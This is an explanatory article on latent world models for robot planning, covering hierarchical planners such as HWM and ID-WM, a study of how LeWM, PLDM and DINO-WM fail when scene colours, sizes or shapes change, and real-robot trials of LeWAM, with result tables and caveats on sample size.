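Hierarchical planners divide a distant goal into nearer ones. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models*, by Zhang, Terver and colleagues, introduced HWM, in which a high-level model predicts in large time steps. This model takes macro-actions as input, each a compressed code for a sequence of actions. The planner first finds a chain of intermediate latents that leads to the goal, then uses an ordinary world model to find the actions that lead from each latent to the next.

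ID-WM, the model that Zhou and colleagues propose, removes actions from the high level altogether. Its high-level model is a diffusion model, which turns random noise into samples by removing the noise step by step. Given the current state and a noise vector $n$, it generates a state that the agent could reach within 25 simulator steps. A different noise vector gives a different reachable state, so CEM can search over noise vectors for a chain of five subgoals that ends near the goal. The cost is

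$$\lVert \hat{s}_5 - s_g \rVert_2 + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_i\big[\max(0, |n_i| - \tau)^p\big]$$

where $\hat{s}_5$ is the last subgoal and $s_g$ the goal. The second term penalises noise values larger than a threshold $\tau$. Without it, CEM could pick extreme noise for which the diffusion model generates states that the agent can't actually reach. A second CEM search finds the actions for each subgoal, and the agent plans a new chain after completing the old one. This procedure doesn't need to know how far away the goal is.

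Zhou and colleagues compared the three approaches on Push-T from images, and ID-WM used DINO-WM as its low-level model. In the last column, both the start and the goal are random.

| | 25 steps | 50 steps | 75 steps | Random goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | 84% | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| HWM | 96% | 46% | 14% | 2% |
| ID-WM | 90% | 60% | 50% | 26% |

Because ID-WM uses DINO-WM for the low-level steps, the difference between the first and last rows comes from the hierarchy. A world model that is reliable for 25 steps can therefore help reach much more distant goals if something else supplies good intermediate targets. ID-WM still failed on half of the goals 75 steps away and on most random goals.

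The 135% improvement in the paper's abstract is a relative gain from a separate set of tests. Averaged over six navigation and Push-T settings, success rose from 41% with a single-level world model to 96% with ID-WM. Nearly all of this gain came from Push-T, because the single-level model already succeeded in 97% of episodes in a medium-sized maze and 88% in the two-room task. The tests used the state of the scene instead of images, which removes the encoder as a source of error. ID-WM is also slower than an ordinary world model because it searches through a diffusion model.

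None of these comparisons combined LeWM with a hierarchical planner. The two would fit together naturally, since a hierarchical planner runs many short searches and LeWM needs little compute for each one. *H-JEPA* (2026) takes a related approach by training a hierarchical world model for visual planning end to end.

### Changed colours, sizes and shapes

In May 2026, Tech Times reported that current world models are brittle, citing a success rate that fell from about 50.8% under "clean conditions" to about 12% when the agent changed colour. The figures come from *stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a software platform for testing world models. All five LeWM authors co-wrote the paper.

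The platform can change one property of a simulated scene for a whole episode. Maes and colleagues trained LeWM, PLDM and DINO-WM on the usual expert recordings of Push-T, in which the scene always looks the same. They then tested the models on starts and goals from recordings of random movement, first with the scene unchanged and then with one property altered. Goals were 25 steps away, and all three models used the usual CEM search.

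| Test on Push-T | LeWM | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard test, expert recordings | 94% | 78% | 92% |
| Random recordings, nothing changed | 50.8% | 50.8% | 20% |
| Colour of the background | 6% | 6% | 10% |
| Colour of the agent | 12% | 8% | 18% |
| Colour of the block | 22% | 18% | 18% |
| Colour of the landmark | 14% | 10% | 20% |
| Size of the agent | 22% | 18% | 4% |
| Size of the block | 20% | 18% | 16% |
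| Shape of the agent | 26% | 52% | 18% |
| Shape of the block | 12% | 14% | 8% |

LeWM had already lost 43 points, and DINO-WM 72, before the scene's appearance changed, so the 50.8% does not isolate the effect of that change. Random movement probably leaves the dot and the block in arrangements that are rare in the expert recordings. The standard test stays so close to the training data that its scores may overstate how well the models handle other arrangements.

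Changing the colour of the landmark, the green T drawn on the surface, cut LeWM's success from 50.8% to 14%, even though the landmark does not affect how anything moves. Training does not force a JEPA to ignore a colour that never varies. LeWM did best when the background stayed close to its original white or shifted toward green, the landmark's colour, and failed as the background turned red, blue or purple.

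DINO-WM's success hardly changed when the agent, the block or the landmark had a new colour, as might be expected from its pretrained encoder, but it started at only 20%, so it could not have fallen far. LeWM's 30-point lead on the random recordings mostly disappeared after a colour change. The even percentages suggest that each altered scene had about 50 episodes, and if so, the remaining gaps are too small to rank the two models. Across all 13 changes that Maes and colleagues tried, LeWM averaged 19% and DINO-WM 13%.

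LeWM's prediction error rose as the tests moved away from the training data, but successful and failed plans had largely overlapping errors. So a developer who monitored only prediction error would have trouble telling when the plans had stopped working.

Tech Times suggested that Klindt and colleagues' theorem about Gaussian data might explain the brittleness. The theorem concerns how the data cover the possible states of a scene, so it could be relevant to the drop on random recordings, where the agent visits unfamiliar states. It does not address changes in the scene's appearance after training, such as a new background colour.

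In the original DINO-WM paper, Zhou and colleagues tested a milder kind of change. They trained DINO-WM on recordings that already varied in layout or object shape, then tested it on new examples. It succeeded in 82% of episodes with unseen wall layouts, compared with 96% when the layout never changed, and in 34% of episodes with unseen shapes, compared with 90% when the shape never changed. Training on varied recordings seems to prepare a model fairly well for walls in new places. New shapes are harder, probably because they change how the object turns when the agent pushes it.

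These results don't contradict the ones from *stable-worldmodel*, where the models had seen only one version of the scene. Finding out whether LeWM's small encoder can learn to handle changes as well as DINOv2 does would require training both models on the same varied recordings. The platform can produce such recordings, since it can vary the scene during data collection too.

### Physical robots

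LeWM's published control tests are all in simulation. Balestriero, an author of both LeWM and LeWAM, wrote with his co-authors in October that the same is true of PLDM and DINO-WM. They named V-JEPA 2-AC, which plans with a frozen pretrained encoder, as a related model that has controlled physical robots.

LeWAM was tested on a real robot arm, with 30 trials per task. The tests compared it with a version that uses a frozen pretrained encoder, V-JEPA 2.1, and with two existing robot policies: Diffusion Policy, which learns by imitation, and π0.5, which also takes written instructions.

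| Successful trials out of 30 | Pick and place | Push-T | Stack rolls of tape | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWAM | 16 | 8 | 6 | 33.3% |
| LeWAM, frozen encoder | 15 | 12 | 5 | 35.6% |
| Diffusion Policy | 19 | 16 | 0 | 38.9% |
| π0.5 | 14 | 3 | 9 | 28.9% |

With 90 trials per method, the differences between the averages could be due to chance. An encoder trained from scratch on 100 to 200 demonstrations per task did about as well as a pretrained one, which is encouraging for LeWM's approach. But the robot carried out LeWAM's proposed actions directly, without a goal image or planning, so the trials tested the model as a policy. The fast planner that produced the simulated results has yet to control a real arm.
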